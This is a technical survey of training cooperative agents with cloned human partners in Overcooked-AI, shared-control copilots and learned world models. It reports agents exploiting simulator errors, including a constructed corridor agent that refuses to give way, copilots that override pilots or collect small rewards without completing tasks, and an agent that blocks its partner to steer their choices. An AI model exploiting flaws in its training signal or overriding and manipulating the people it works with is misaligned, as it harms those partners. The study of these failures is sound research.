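Training selects agents with high simulated scores, so it favors agents whose scores are raised by the clone's errors, even if those errors are as likely to lower a given agent's score as to raise it. Suppose 100 candidate agents would each earn 8 points with people, and the clone's errors shift each simulated score by an independent, normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best of the 100 will score about 10.5 in simulation. A developer who picks that agent will expect it to earn 10.5 points with people, but it will earn 8.

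When the candidates differ in quality, selection can also pick a worse agent. Write $\hat J$ for the return with the clone and $J$ for the return with people. If $\hat\pi$ has the highest simulated return, then for any alternative $\pi'$,

$$J(\pi')-J(\hat\pi) \le \left[J(\pi')-\hat J(\pi')\right]+\left[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\right].$$

The loss from choosing $\hat\pi$ over an alternative is at most the amount by which evaluation with the clone underestimates the alternative's performance plus the amount by which it overestimates the performance of $\hat\pi$. Selection favors agents whose performance is overestimated by a large amount.

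Reinforcement learning applies much stronger selection than choosing from 100 candidates, because it adjusts the policy over millions of steps and keeps whatever raises the return. Ross and Bagnell explain that where data are scarce, a learned model may greatly overestimate the return from acting, which encourages the optimized policy to go there. Optimization therefore partly causes the mismatch between the data and the policy's behavior, and they consider the worst case likely in practice.

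### A corridor for one

A constructed example shows how this can hurt people. An agent and its partner are cooking in a kitchen with a corridor that only one of them can pass through at a time. The agent can take a cautious route around the corridor, which always earns 8 points. It can also enter the corridor and refuse to give way, which earns 10 points if its partner gives way and 0 otherwise. If the partner gives way with probability $q$, refusing earns $10q$ points on average, so it beats the cautious route only if $q$ is above 0.8.

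| Partner | Gives way | Cautious route | Insisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 0.95 | 8 | 9.5 |
| People | 0.40 | 8 | 4 |

Training prefers 9.5 to 8, so the agent insists. People then get 4, half of what the cautious agent would have earned with them.

The clone can make this error and still predict recorded play well, because the recordings would contain few standoffs. People who see each other coming rarely meet in the middle of a corridor. But an agent that refuses to give way could cause a standoff at every crossing.

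Whether the clone's error crosses the break-even point matters more than its size. A clone that gives way with probability 0.75 is wrong by 0.35, but training with it still produces the cautious agent. If people give way with probability 0.78 and the clone with 0.82, an error of 0.04 changes the agent's choice, although people then lose only 0.2 points. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as this kind of reversal, in which one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment.

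The opposite error is harder to notice. If people give way with probability 0.95 and the clone with probability 0.4, the agent takes the cautious route and earns 8 with both. Because the simulated and real scores match, comparing them doesn't reveal that the riskier route would average 9.5 with people.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) adds a kitchen of this type, called Bottleneck, to Overcooked-AI, and the data include 28 recorded games between people. A direct test would be to count how often people and their clones give way to an insistent agent in this kitchen.

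### Three faults

An agent trained with an inaccurate clone can go wrong in three ways:

- *False response.* The agent profits from something the clone does and people don't do, such as giving way in the corridor.
- *Missing behavior.* People do something the clone never does, and the agent handles it badly because it has had no practice.
- *Unused ability.* People can do something helpful that the clone cannot, above all learn during play, and the agent never learns to make use of it.

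False responses and missing behavior in the clone both make the agent's real score lower than its simulated one, so a drop in score isn't enough to identify which error caused it. If the agent doesn't use an ability that people have but the clone lacks, its score may not drop, because the simulated score never included the benefit of that ability.

Direct evidence of a false response must show that the clone responds in a certain way, that people in the same situation do not, and that the agent's return depends on the difference.

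Carroll and colleagues give only partial evidence that agents exploit the clone's errors in Overcooked-AI. They conjecture that reinforcement learning will exploit the clone, but give no example. Exploitation could explain the gap in scores between their clone-trained agent and the reference agent, but behavior missing from the clone could explain it equally well. In Coordination Ring, the agent insists on the shorter route, which is their best candidate for behavior learned from a false response by the clone, but they didn't count how often the clone and real people gave way.

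In games between people and agents, the clones predicted people's actions much better than the self-play agents did. Testing on these games is closer to what the bound requires than testing on games between people. But the result is an average over all the recorded play, so the clones could still make a large error in a rare standoff on which the agent depends.

### Copilots trained with poor pilots

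Research on *shared control*, in which a person and an assistant steer the same machine, also covers missing behavior. In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, Schaff and Walter (2020) trained "copilots" that add a correction to each of the pilot's commands. They cloned nine novice pilots for a task of landing a simulated spaceship and 14 for a task of flying a simulated drone to a target. During training, the program switched between the clones at random.

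They also trained copilots with two artificial pilots, both skilled agents with a handicap. The laggy pilot often repeated its last action, and the noisy pilot acted at random half the time. The table gives the landing and crash percentages for each spaceship copilot with each pilot.

| Copilot trained with | Laggy pilot: landed / crashed | Noisy pilot: landed / crashed | Clones: landed / crashed |
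|---|---|---|---|
| No copilot | 38.9 / 56.7 | 19.9 / 79.4 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Laggy pilot | 55.2 / 39.7 | 49.3 / 49.5 | 0.9 / 98.8 |
| Noisy pilot | 82.8 / 7.3 | 86.6 / 3.6 | 14.7 / 48.1 |
| Clones | 62.4 / 29.3 | 60.2 / 16.1 | 0.3 / 1.5 |

The clone-trained copilot eliminated nearly all of the clones' crashes but did not help them land. It also helped the laggy pilot less than the copilot trained with the noisy pilot did. Schaff and Walter conjecture that the noisy pilot made training more varied. Another possible reason is that the clones hardly ever landed, so their copilot got little practice helping a pilot who was about to succeed.

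Real drone pilots had a similar problem. To stabilize the drone, their clone-trained copilot often overrode their commands, and more flights ran out of time. The overriding was observed directly, but its cause is inferred. The clones crashed in 90 percent of their drone flights without help, so overriding them in training seldom spoiled a good flight, which may be why the copilot learned to do it.

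The reward is another possible cause, because it penalized crashes and large corrections but did not depend on the pilot's target. A drone copilot trained with the laggy pilot cut that same pilot's success rate from 67.6 to 6.0 percent while nearly eliminating crashes. The pilot was the same in training and testing, so errors in a human model can't explain the drop in success. Real pilots still did better with the clone-trained copilots than without help in both tasks.

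A low score can also mean that training failed. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copilots for people who operate a robot arm remotely. They made one clone for each of three assembly tasks, using less than five minutes of recordings per task. Alone, the clones got 84 percent of the way to meshing a gear, 71 percent to inserting a peg and 3 percent to threading a nut. With copilots trained to help them, the clones got only 70, 40 and 0 percent.

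An agent that had learned to exploit its training partner would do well with that partner, but these copilots did not. Sha and colleagues think the copilots' early corrections moved the arm into positions the clones had no data for. The pair then rarely completed the task, so the copilots learned to collect the small rewards available without completing it. Training had also stopped at a poor solution for the Overcooked-AI agent that left the cooking to the clone. Novices later did worse at gear meshing with the clone-trained copilot than with another copilot, but the clone-trained copilot had not done well with its clone either, so this result is not evidence of exploitation. Developers should check an agent's score with its own training clone before they interpret a low score with people.

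### Partners who learn

Carroll and colleagues point out that an agent trained with the memoryless Overcooked-AI clone cannot learn to take advantage of people's adaptation. This follows from how the clone works, but measuring how much it hurts the agent's performance requires experiments.

In the corridor example, suppose a person gives way with probability 0.4 at the first five crossings, then learns the agent's habit and gives way with probability 0.95. Over 30 crossings, insisting earns 257.5 on average and the cautious route earns 240. A clone that perfectly matches the person's first reaction would give way with probability 0.4 every time, so insisting would earn only 120 on average in training, and the agent would never discover that people learn to step aside. The shared score counts stepping aside as a gain, whether or not people like doing it.

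A recurrent clone like the Minecraft one could in principle change its behavior during a session, but it can learn only the kinds of change found in the recordings it was trained on.

*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) shows that agents can benefit from changing what people do. Offline reinforcement learning estimates the value of actions from a fixed set of recordings, so it needs neither a simulator nor a clone. The agents learned from recorded Overcooked-AI games between people and then played with 10 real users.

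In one task, a soup earned double the reward if the human delivered it. The agent learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner and leave to fetch ingredients. In one game, the person dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. The recordings showed people leaving plates on counters and people picking up plates that happened to be close. The learning algorithm combined these two behaviors into a strategy that nobody in the recordings had used.

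In another task, soups made only of tomatoes earned double, but the human partner didn't know this. Hong and colleagues trained an agent that estimates its partner's current strategy from recent play. The agent blocked the way to the onions until its partner turned toward the tomatoes, then went back to its own work. With people, it outscored agents trained by other methods, including ordinary offline reinforcement learning. With a scripted partner that always fetched onions, all the agents scored about the same.

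This comparison is the clearest evidence that a partner who cannot respond hides real differences between agents. It does not show how much a clone would hide, because Hong and colleagues tested no clone-trained agent and a clone is less rigid than the script. The clone's input includes the nearest dish, so it might well pick up a plate left beside it. But the clone has no memory, so it cannot keep to tomatoes after the agent has stopped blocking the onions.

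The evidence that people changed in this lasting way is weaker. Teams earned much more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign of successful influence. But earnings would rise somewhat with any partner, because the players start without a finished soup.

People and agents can also adapt to each other. In *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Shafti, Tjomsland et al., 2020), a person and a robot tilted a tray together to roll a ball into a hole, each controlling one axis. Seven people each trained an agent over 80 attempts, then played with their own agent and with agents trained by others. The three who did best with their own agents scored much lower with one of the other agents, while three who did less well with their own did better with that same agent. This suggests, though from only seven people's scores, that an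 agent comes to fit the person it trains with, so even a perfect clone of one player could be a poor model of another.

### The same problem in learned world models

Some agents train in a *world model*, a network trained to predict the next situation from the current one and the agent's action. Adding a clone to the Overcooked-AI simulator makes it a partly learned world model. If the clone's error in situation $s$ is $\varepsilon(s)$, the error in the probabilities of the next situation is at most $\varepsilon(s)$. Results about world models therefore apply to training with a clone, provided that the person chooses actions from the current situation alone.

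*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that some reversal is practically unavoidable. The theorem covers agents that can vary their action probabilities freely and models that distinguish at all between good and bad policies. Unless such a model ranks all policies exactly as the real environment does, it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order. This holds even among near-optimal policies. However, the reversal may be tiny, and the agent may never find it during training.

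The paper also limits how large a reversal can be. With rewards between 0 and 1, the model and the real environment cannot both disagree by more than $m$ points about a pair of policies if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \sqrt{\frac{m}{\delta}},$$

where $\delta$ is the model's largest error in any situation. At an effective horizon of 20 steps and a $\delta$ of 0.01, this rules out reversals of more than about 4 points, out of a maximum return of 20. With the corridor's error of 0.55 it rules out nothing. A developer can't measure $\delta$ for a clone anyway, because it includes situations that nobody recorded.

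The rule suggests training for a shorter horizon. *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (2024) analyzes training with a lower discount factor than is used for evaluation. The lower factor reduces the damage from model errors but adds another error, because the agent undervalues later rewards. An assistant trained this way might stop doing preparatory work, such as digging a foundation, that is rewarded only later.

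Researchers have observed exploitation directly in world models. In *Domain Generalization for Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Clark, Chung and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated running robot inside learned models of it. Some agents earned extreme returns in the model they had trained with, far from their returns in the actual simulator. Models that predicted new data better also did not reliably produce better agents, much as the best predictor in Minecraft was not the best training partner. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) found that a model's error rises during training as the agent's policy moves away from the one that collected the data.

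These measurements are easy to make because the researchers can run the true environment as often as they like. Making the same comparison for a clone would require people to play with many versions of the agent.

Errors about physics are also easier to recognize than errors about human behavior. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) corrects world models using judgments about which of two imagined sequences is more realistic. Its example is an agent that escapes a maze by passing through a wall, which anyone can see is impossible. A cloned cook that steps aside in a corridor looks human, and the error becomes visible only when somebody counts how often real cooks step aside.

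People, unlike physical laws, change in response to the agent, so the analogy fails in one important respect. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper in which Robert Lucas argued that a policy based on a model of past behavior can fail once people adapt to the policy. More recordings of people playing with each other would not fix this problem.

### A simulated pilot that replays recordings

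Sha and colleagues tried to repair the human model for their robot arm by replacing the clone with a *nearest-neighbor* pilot, which looks up recorded actions instead of computing new ones. It works in three steps:

1. It finds the recorded commands closest to the current one in hand position, hand angle and gripper opening.
2. It picks one of them at random, with closer ones more likely, and replays the next 5 to 15 recorded commands.
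3. It adds occasional bursts of small random movements, so that the copilot also practices slightly outside the recordings.

The clone can output a strange command in an unfamiliar position. The nearest-neighbor pilot always starts from an action a person took, so its commands stay coherent when the copilot pushes the arm off course.

With the copilot trained this way, the nearest-neighbor pilot's progress rose from 87 to 100 percent in gear meshing, from 85 to 99 percent in peg insertion and from 16 to 81 percent in nut threading. The clones also did far better with this copilot than with the copilots that had trained with them, reaching 97, 83 and 21 percent on the same tasks. In gear meshing, real novices succeeded more often and worked faster with the new copilot than with the clone-trained one, and they rated it better at following their intentions.

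The repair makes training more stable, but the simulated person may still respond incorrectly. Every replayed command comes from a person, but possibly from a different situation. In the corridor, a nearest-neighbor partner might replay someone stepping aside to fetch an onion, and the agent would still learn that insisting works. The method also assumes that people operate the arm the same way with and without help. Sha and colleagues acknowledge that users may change their strategy once a copilot is present, and propose updating the simulated pilot while people use the system.

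## Training with a wider range of partners

The nearest-neighbor pilot replaces one simulated person with a better one. A developer can also train the agent with many different partners, so that it cannot depend on the errors of any one of them. Whether those partners should imitate people depends on why training with a clone works better than self-play. The agent could become a better teammate because a clone acts more like a person than a self-play partner does, or because a clone is clumsier and less predictable.

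Population-based training and planning should both cope with unfamiliar situations, but they also did poorly with the held-out clone. Carroll and colleagues therefore doubted that clumsiness alone explains the gain, though neither result settles the question.

They also proposed adding several human models to a partner population. They thought each model could be inaccurate as long as the models together covered the range of human behavior.

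### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues built a varied population with no human data at all. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, works in three steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, each from different random starting weights. Agents that never meet can settle on different conventions, such as passing each other on the left or on the right.
2. Save three versions, or *checkpoints*, of each agent: one before any training, one when it reaches half of its final reward, and one at the end. They stand for a beginner, an average player and an expert.
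3. Freeze all 96 partners and train a new agent with them, drawing one at random for each episode.

The new agent learns a best response to the population as a whole:

$$\pi_R^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi_R} \frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{96} J(\pi_i, \pi_R).$$

The partners never change, so the agent has to adjust to them. Producing the early checkpoints takes no extra training, because every agent passes through those stages.

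To find out which kind of variety mattered, Strouse and colleagues removed the early checkpoints, leaving 32 experts. They also varied the partners' networks, giving some a memory and making some much smaller. The table shows average deliveries per 540-step episode across five kitchens.

| Test partner | Full method | Experts only | Full method, varied networks | Experts only, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
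| Held-out clone | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

When trained without the early checkpoints, the agent made fewer than half as many deliveries with the held-out clone. With an untrained partner, it delivered about one soup per episode, so it had hardly learned to cook without a competent teammate. Expert partners may follow many different conventions, but they give the agent no practice with someone who is slow, idle or confused. People spend much of an Overcooked-AI game standing still, which a self-play agent rarely encounters in training.

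The comparison also reduced the population from 96 partners to 32, so having fewer partners may explain some of the loss. Strouse and colleagues also didn't test a population with one convention and many skill levels, so the table doesn't show how much the different conventions contributed.

The full method outscored the clone-trained agent when paired with a held-out clone and in a trial with 114 people. This favors variety over human-likeness, but the comparison was uneven because the full method used 96 training partners and the clone-trained agent had only one. Strouse and colleagues cite *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, which found that training with several clones makes an agent more robust than training with one, at least when it is tested with other agents. They suggest combining variety with human-like play.

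Of the three faults that an inaccurate clone can cause, Fictitious Co-Play mainly addresses missing behavior, but it can also protect against false responses. In the corridor example, refusing to give way is the better choice only if the partner gives way more than 80 percent of the time. If half the partners do so 95 percent of the time and the other half 40 percent, the average is 67.5 percent, and an agent that can't tell them apart takes the cautious route. But all the skilled partners learned to maximize the same score, so they may all give way whenever that scores higher. The population would then contain the same error as the clone.

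The method avoids having to record people, but it requires training dozens of agents for every kitchen. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population of agents. The method also needs a known, fixed reward, so the agent learns to work with different partners on one task but doesn't learn to infer what a partner wants.

### Noise and unfamiliar situations

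A cheaper way to get a clumsy partner is to add random moves to a copy of the agent. Yan and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, call their version of this E3T. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) gives the partner's policy as

$$\pi_p = \epsilon\,\pi_{\text{random}} + (1-\epsilon)\,\pi_{\text{copy}}.$$

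If $\epsilon$ is 0.3, for example, the partner acts at random 30 percent of the time and otherwise plays as the agent does. A second network learns to predict the partner's next action from the partner's recent behavior, and the agent receives that prediction as an input.

E3T needs neither recordings nor a population, and it did better than Fictitious Co-Play in a later trial with people. This supports the view that much of a clone's usefulness comes from noise. However, the prediction network may account for some of the gain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

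In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of unfamiliar situations more carefully. They trained ten agents separately in self-play. At intervals they paired the agents with one another, saved every tenth situation from those games, and used the saved situations as starting points for more self-play. Each agent therefore practiced in the situations that mixed pairs get into without training with another agent.

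| Layout | Usual starts: own copy / other agents | Varied starts: own copy / other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

In Counter Circuit, the average score with other agents more than doubled. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures between separately trained agents in Overcooked-AI come from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible conventions. An agent that can make soup from any ordinary position may still freeze when its partner leaves plates on several counters.

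They then designed kitchens in which only one cook can see which soup to make. In one of these, agents with varied starts scored 165 with their own copies but −16 with other agents, no better than the −12 of ordinary self-play agents. Fictitious Co-Play scored only 6, although its population was small. The agents had developed signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter, that unfamiliar partners could not interpret.

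These experiments involved neither people nor clones, but they suggest when it should matter that a training partner behaves like a human. If both cooks can see everything and know the recipe, practice in enough situations can replace much of the human data. But when a person has information the agent lacks, such practice cannot teach the agent what the person's actions mean. The Minecraft assistant always lacks such information, because only its partner can see the house.

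### Changing the kitchen as well

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained one self-play agent across many kitchens, as Carroll and colleagues had proposed. Their program generates each kitchen by taking the walls of one of the five standard layouts, placing the pots, onions, plates and serving counters at random, and rotating the result. It can produce about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens. Training ran for 3 billion steps and excluded the five standard layouts.

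A small game shows why this might help with new partners. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and must enter different target squares. If the squares never move, a self-play pair can settle on one agent going up and the other down, but this fails with a new partner that has learned the reverse. If the squares and starting positions change every episode, a fixed rule no longer works, so each agent has to watch where the other is going. Agents trained this way reached 0.931 of the maximum reward with new partners on a grid that had not appeared in training, where perfect play would earn 0.955.

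In Overcooked-AI, agents trained in a single kitchen with Fictitious Co-Play or E3T scored zero in all 100 newly generated kitchens, while an agent trained across multiple kitchens could cook in them. In tests with 80 people on two of the standard layouts, the multi-kitchen agent outscored the Fictitious Co-Play agent but not the E3T agent, which had trained in those layouts.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* found that agents trained across varied kitchens still develop some different conventions. In Coordination Ring, some agents carry an onion clockwise from the bottom left corner and others carry it counterclockwise. The paper's method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, therefore varies both the kitchen and the partner. It trains six partners in self-play across generated kitchens and keeps early, middle and late checkpoints of each. It then trains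 a new agent with these partners across the same range of kitchens.

Jha and colleagues had tried a similar combination without success. The new method adds a task that may explain the difference: the agent's network must predict the next situation from what has happened so far and from the agent's own action. If $m$ is a kitchen and $\pi_p$ a partner, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{m,\,\pi_p}\big[J_m(\pi_p,\pi_R)\big] - \lambda L_{\text{pred}},$$

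where $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction loss and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The next situation depends on the partner's move, so the network has to learn something about the partner to predict it. Removing this task clearly lowered scores with new partners.

The agent adjusts to its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent is holding an onion. The upper pot needs one more onion, and the right-hand pot, which is closer, needs two. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually drops the onion in the closer pot, since the partner will probably bring the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to walk to the upper pot so that at least one soup starts cooking.

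In a trial with 73 people, the agent scored significantly higher than five others, including Fictitious Co-Play and the agent trained only across kitchens. None of the six used human data, and the trial didn't include a clone-trained agent or an E3T agent. The trial is good evidence for varying kitchens and partners together, but it leaves open whether human data would help further.

The partners in this population varied about as much as those in Fictitious Co-Play, at 0.299 and 0.309 on a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation. CoMeDi, a method that deliberately trains partners with incompatible strategies, measured 0.429, yet its agent scored lower with people, so the kind of variety seems to matter more than the amount.

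Like Fictitious Co-Play, this approach mainly addresses missing behavior. Training each agent takes 3 billion steps, and each stage takes about a day on a cluster of graphics processors. The approach also requires a program that generates solvable versions of the task, which is straightforward for kitchens but harder for most work that people want help with.

### Generating partners from recordings

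A *generative model* of partners keeps the human data and adds variety to it. The Overcooked-AI clone blends all its recorded players into one. Liang and colleagues instead train a model, GAMMA, that represents each player's style by a list of 16 numbers, $z$. It is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks:

- The *encoder* reads a recorded game $\tau$ and estimates which values of $z$ would describe the player.
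- The *decoder* receives $z$ and the game so far, $h_t$, and predicts the player's next action.

They train both networks to lower

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\left[-\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, h_t)\right] + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

The first term is the behavior cloning loss with $z$ as an extra input. The second term keeps the styles close to a standard normal distribution, so that a randomly drawn $z$ is likely to produce a sensible player. To train an agent, the program draws a new $z$ for each episode and uses the decoder as the partner. Some draws fall between recorded styles, so the agent also trains with partners who are not in the data.

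A few dozen human games are too few to train such a model reliably, so Liang and colleagues first trained it on 100,000 games between artificial agents. They then adjusted the decoder to the human recordings and ran those recordings through the encoder to find their average style, $\bar z$. The program draws partners from $\mathcal{N}(\bar z, I)$ instead of $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$, so more of the partners have styles near those of real players.

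This shifts the center of the distribution without changing its spread. If half the recorded players go clockwise and half go counterclockwise, their average could be close to a style that no person has. Sampling partners around several centers might work better if there are enough recordings.

The agent trained with human-centered partners had the highest average score in a trial with 80 people in two kitchens. In the kitchen that also had tomatoes, however, its lead over an ordinary clone-trained agent could easily be due to chance. When Liang and colleagues trained the generative model on human games alone, it improved on the clone in one kitchen but not in the other. The human data therefore seems most useful for choosing which artificial partners to train with.

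In the same trial, the clone-trained agent outscored Fictitious Co-Play, which trains with varied partners but no human data, in both kitchens. Strouse and colleagues had found the reverse. One possible reason is that Liang and colleagues used only eight self-play agents, with three checkpoints each, while the original method used 32. The clone-trained agent's lead was larger in the tomato kitchen, where a partner may be making either of two soups and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. That fits the idea that human data matters more when the agent must work out what its partner intends, but a single kitchen is weak evidence.

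Training with generated partners does not always work better than training with noisy ones. In tests for *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), E3T, which uses noisy partners, outscored GAMMA, which uses generated ones, when GAMMA was trained on artificial populations. This may be partly because partners are drawn at random, so much of the training can go to partners the agent already handles well. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) adds adversarial training to the generative model to find harder partners.

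GAMMA addresses missing behavior and weakens false responses that only some styles show, but it cannot supply a behavior that is absent from all of its data. When Liang and colleagues trained it on a CoMeDi population that never used tomatoes, the agent learned no tomato strategy. The main experiments took about 3,600 GPU hours, in addition to the work of making the artificial population and recording people.

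### Adapting from earlier episodes

An agent that has practiced with many partners still has to work out which kind it has now. One episode may be too short for that, but an assistant that works with the same person repeatedly can use earlier episodes. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do this. Their Coordination Transformer learns in four steps:

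1. Create artificial partners with hidden preferences, such as a reward for staying on the same tile or a penalty for picking up dishes.
2. Train a best response to each partner by reinforcement learning, and keep 36 varied pairs.
3. Record each pair playing together.
4. Give the transformer five episodes from one pair and a separate situation, and train it to predict what that pair's best-response agent would do there.

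The transformer starts with no episodes with a new partner, then adds each one after it ends and drops the oldest. Its weights stay fixed. Keeping more than five episodes made it perform worse, probably because the older ones no longer reflected how the pair was playing.

Wang, Chuang and colleagues tested the agent with 10 to 15 new artificial partners in each of five layouts. It averaged 68.8 points, against 56.2 for HSP, an agent trained by reinforcement learning with the same kind of partners. Most of its improvement came within the first 15 episodes. After a sudden change of partner, it took one to six episodes to recover. In the ordinary Coordination Ring, it scored 38.3 and HSP scored 41.1, a difference within the variation between training runs. In a version of that layout with several recipes, it scored 46.0 and HSP scored 29.4.

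The test partners had hidden preferences of the same general type as the training partners, so they were probably easier to recognize than people are. In a trial in Coordination Ring, 36 people played eight rounds in a row with each agent. The results also favored the transformer, although it had trained on no human data.

This method addresses missing behavior by letting the agent change its response when a partner turns out to be unusual. It doesn't teach the agent to make use of people's own learning, because the training partners' preferences and policies stay fixed. Its drawbacks are that it requires 36 pairs of agents and that the agent knows least about each new person during the first few episodes.

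### Recording people with the current agent

All of these methods work around the clone's errors. Carroll and colleagues suggested refitting the clone to games between people and the current agent, which would correct those errors.

The agent's behavior then shows which data are missing. In the corridor example, an agent that refuses to give way produces the standoffs that the original recordings lack. If people give way 40 percent of the time, recording 50 standoffs would give an estimate of that rate with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough for the agent to learn that the rate is below 80 percent and that insisting is a poor strategy.

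Refitting works best against responses that the clone gives but people don't, because the agent seeks them out. If the clone has a memory, it could also learn from the new games how people learn the agent's habits. Refitting may not correct the opposite error, where the clone lacks a response that people do give. If the clone gives way too rarely, the agent avoids the corridor, so the new recordings contain no standoffs and the clone never improves there. Developers would have to make the agent enter the corridor occasionally.

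Carroll and colleagues left this for future work, so their experiments don't show how many rounds it would take. Each round requires recruiting volunteers, some of whom must play with an agent that still has bad habits. Each retrained agent may also find a different error, in which case the previous round's recordings would contain little information about it.

### Penalizing unfamiliar situations

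If new recordings are too expensive, developers can discourage the agent from going where the clone is unreliable. They subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s).$$

Here $u(s)$ estimates how unfamiliar the situation is, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. One way to compute $u$ is to fit several clones to the same recordings and measure how much their predictions differ. In the corridor, insisting earned 9.5 points with the clone and the cautious route earned 8, so the agent would choose the cautious route if the expected penalty for insisting were more than 1.5 points.

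Training with a wider range of partners targets false responses and needs no more human data. It fails if the clones all make the same mistake. For instance, if people in the recordings nearly always kept moving, every clone might keep moving in a standoff too. It also doesn't prepare the agent for missing behavior, since people can create unfamiliar situations on their own.

The penalty may also suppress useful help. The Minecraft recordings include only one helper. An assistant that builds faster or in a different order than that helper soon produces half-finished houses unlike any in the recordings. A strong penalty would push the assistant back toward doing little, the same result PPO had already produced.

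Hu and colleagues tested a related restriction in Hanabi. They kept the agent's play close to human play while it learned a best response to their human model, rather than penalizing unfamiliar situations. An agent that plays somewhat like a person should also tend to stay in situations that people know. Expert players played repeatedly with this agent and with an ordinary best response to a clone, and they did better with this agent. But it also had a better human model and used search during play to handle unfamiliar situations, so the restriction may account for only part of the gain.

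## Testing without real people

Trials with people are too slow and expensive to run on every version of an agent. Strouse and colleagues therefore tested their agents with held-out simulated partners first, and used the results to decide which agents people should play with. Tests with simulated partners can weed out bad agents, but whether they also identify the best agent depends on how the simulated partners differ from people.

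### Accuracy of the human model

Before training any agent, a developer can check a human model by comparing its behavior with recordings it was not fitted to. A poor match may mean the model has memorized its data or cannot do the task. But a close match doesn't guarantee a good training partner. In Minecraft, piKL models produced better assistants than the plain clone did, even though the clone predicted people more accurately.

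*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, published in October 2026, measures this mismatch in two tasks. In highway driving, the agent controls one car and human models control the cars around it. In object handover, the agent controls a hand that reaches for an object a simulated person is holding out. The researchers used drone recordings of German motorways to build eight driver models. Three are rule-based models from traffic research, three are neural networks fitted to the recordings (the simplest is a plain clone), and two accelerate at random. The researchers also built six models of the person handing over the object.

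They fitted the models to one part of the recordings for training agents, and again to another part for testing them. They then trained an agent with each model and paired every agent with every test model. Let $R_i$ be the average reward, across all the test models, of the agent trained with model $i$. If a similarity measure ranks model $k$ as the most human-like, the regret of relying on that measure is

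$$\text{regret} = \frac{\max_i R_i - R_k}{\max_i R_i - \min_i R_i}.$$

A regret of 0 means that the measure picked the most useful training partner, and 1 means that it picked the least useful.

| Similarity measure | Regret, driving | Regret, handover |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 0 to 0.85 | 1 |
| Density | about 0 to 0.85 | 0 to 0.07 |
| Average difference in features such as speed | 0 | 1 |

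The Fréchet distance compares the distributions of simulated and recorded movements, while density reflects how closely the simulated movements cluster around recorded ones. Both require compressing each movement into a short list of numbers, and the ranges come from different ways of doing this. In driving, changing only the width of the network that does the compressing changed the regret of the Fréchet distance from 0 to 0.61. Regret depends only on a measure's top choice, so it can jump when two models swap places in the ranking. Even so, none of the measures in the study was reliable across both tasks.

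In driving, the plain clone scored best on the feature measure, although it crashed in 63 percent of its own runs. The other two networks crashed in 45 and 49 percent of theirs, and the rule-based drivers almost never crashed. Yet the agent trained with the plain clone had the highest average reward, or was within rounding error of the highest.

An inaccurate model of human driving can still train a good agent if it gives the agent practice with emergencies. Rule-based drivers are predictable, so an agent surrounded by them meets few emergencies. A clone that swerves creates many, and what the agent learns from them also works in calmer traffic. Agents trained with the neural networks did fairly well among rule-based drivers, while agents trained with rule-based drivers did worse among the networks. Training an agent with the same type of driver it would be tested with didn't always help.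 In tests with one rule-based model, the agent trained with that type of model averaged 26.9, and agents trained with five other types scored higher. They could not have outscored a true best response to that model, but a short training run only approximates one.

Difficult training partners did not always produce good agents. The random drivers crashed in more than 90 percent of runs, and the agents trained with them were poor. The pattern was also weaker in handover, where both sides work toward the same goal, so it may not apply to assistants.

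Another weakness is that the study's definition of usefulness favors agents that are used to erratic traffic. It averages the reward over all eight types of driver, five of which crashed in more than 40 percent of their runs. The results show that similarity to human data is a poor guide to how an agent will do with other models, but no real person drove alongside these agents, so we don't know which would do best with people.

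### A held-out clone

Carroll and colleagues tested the agent itself in Overcooked-AI by pairing it with a held-out clone, in games where each player's moves affect the other's. This test can detect an agent that depends on the quirks of the clone it trained with, but not one that depends on errors both clones share.

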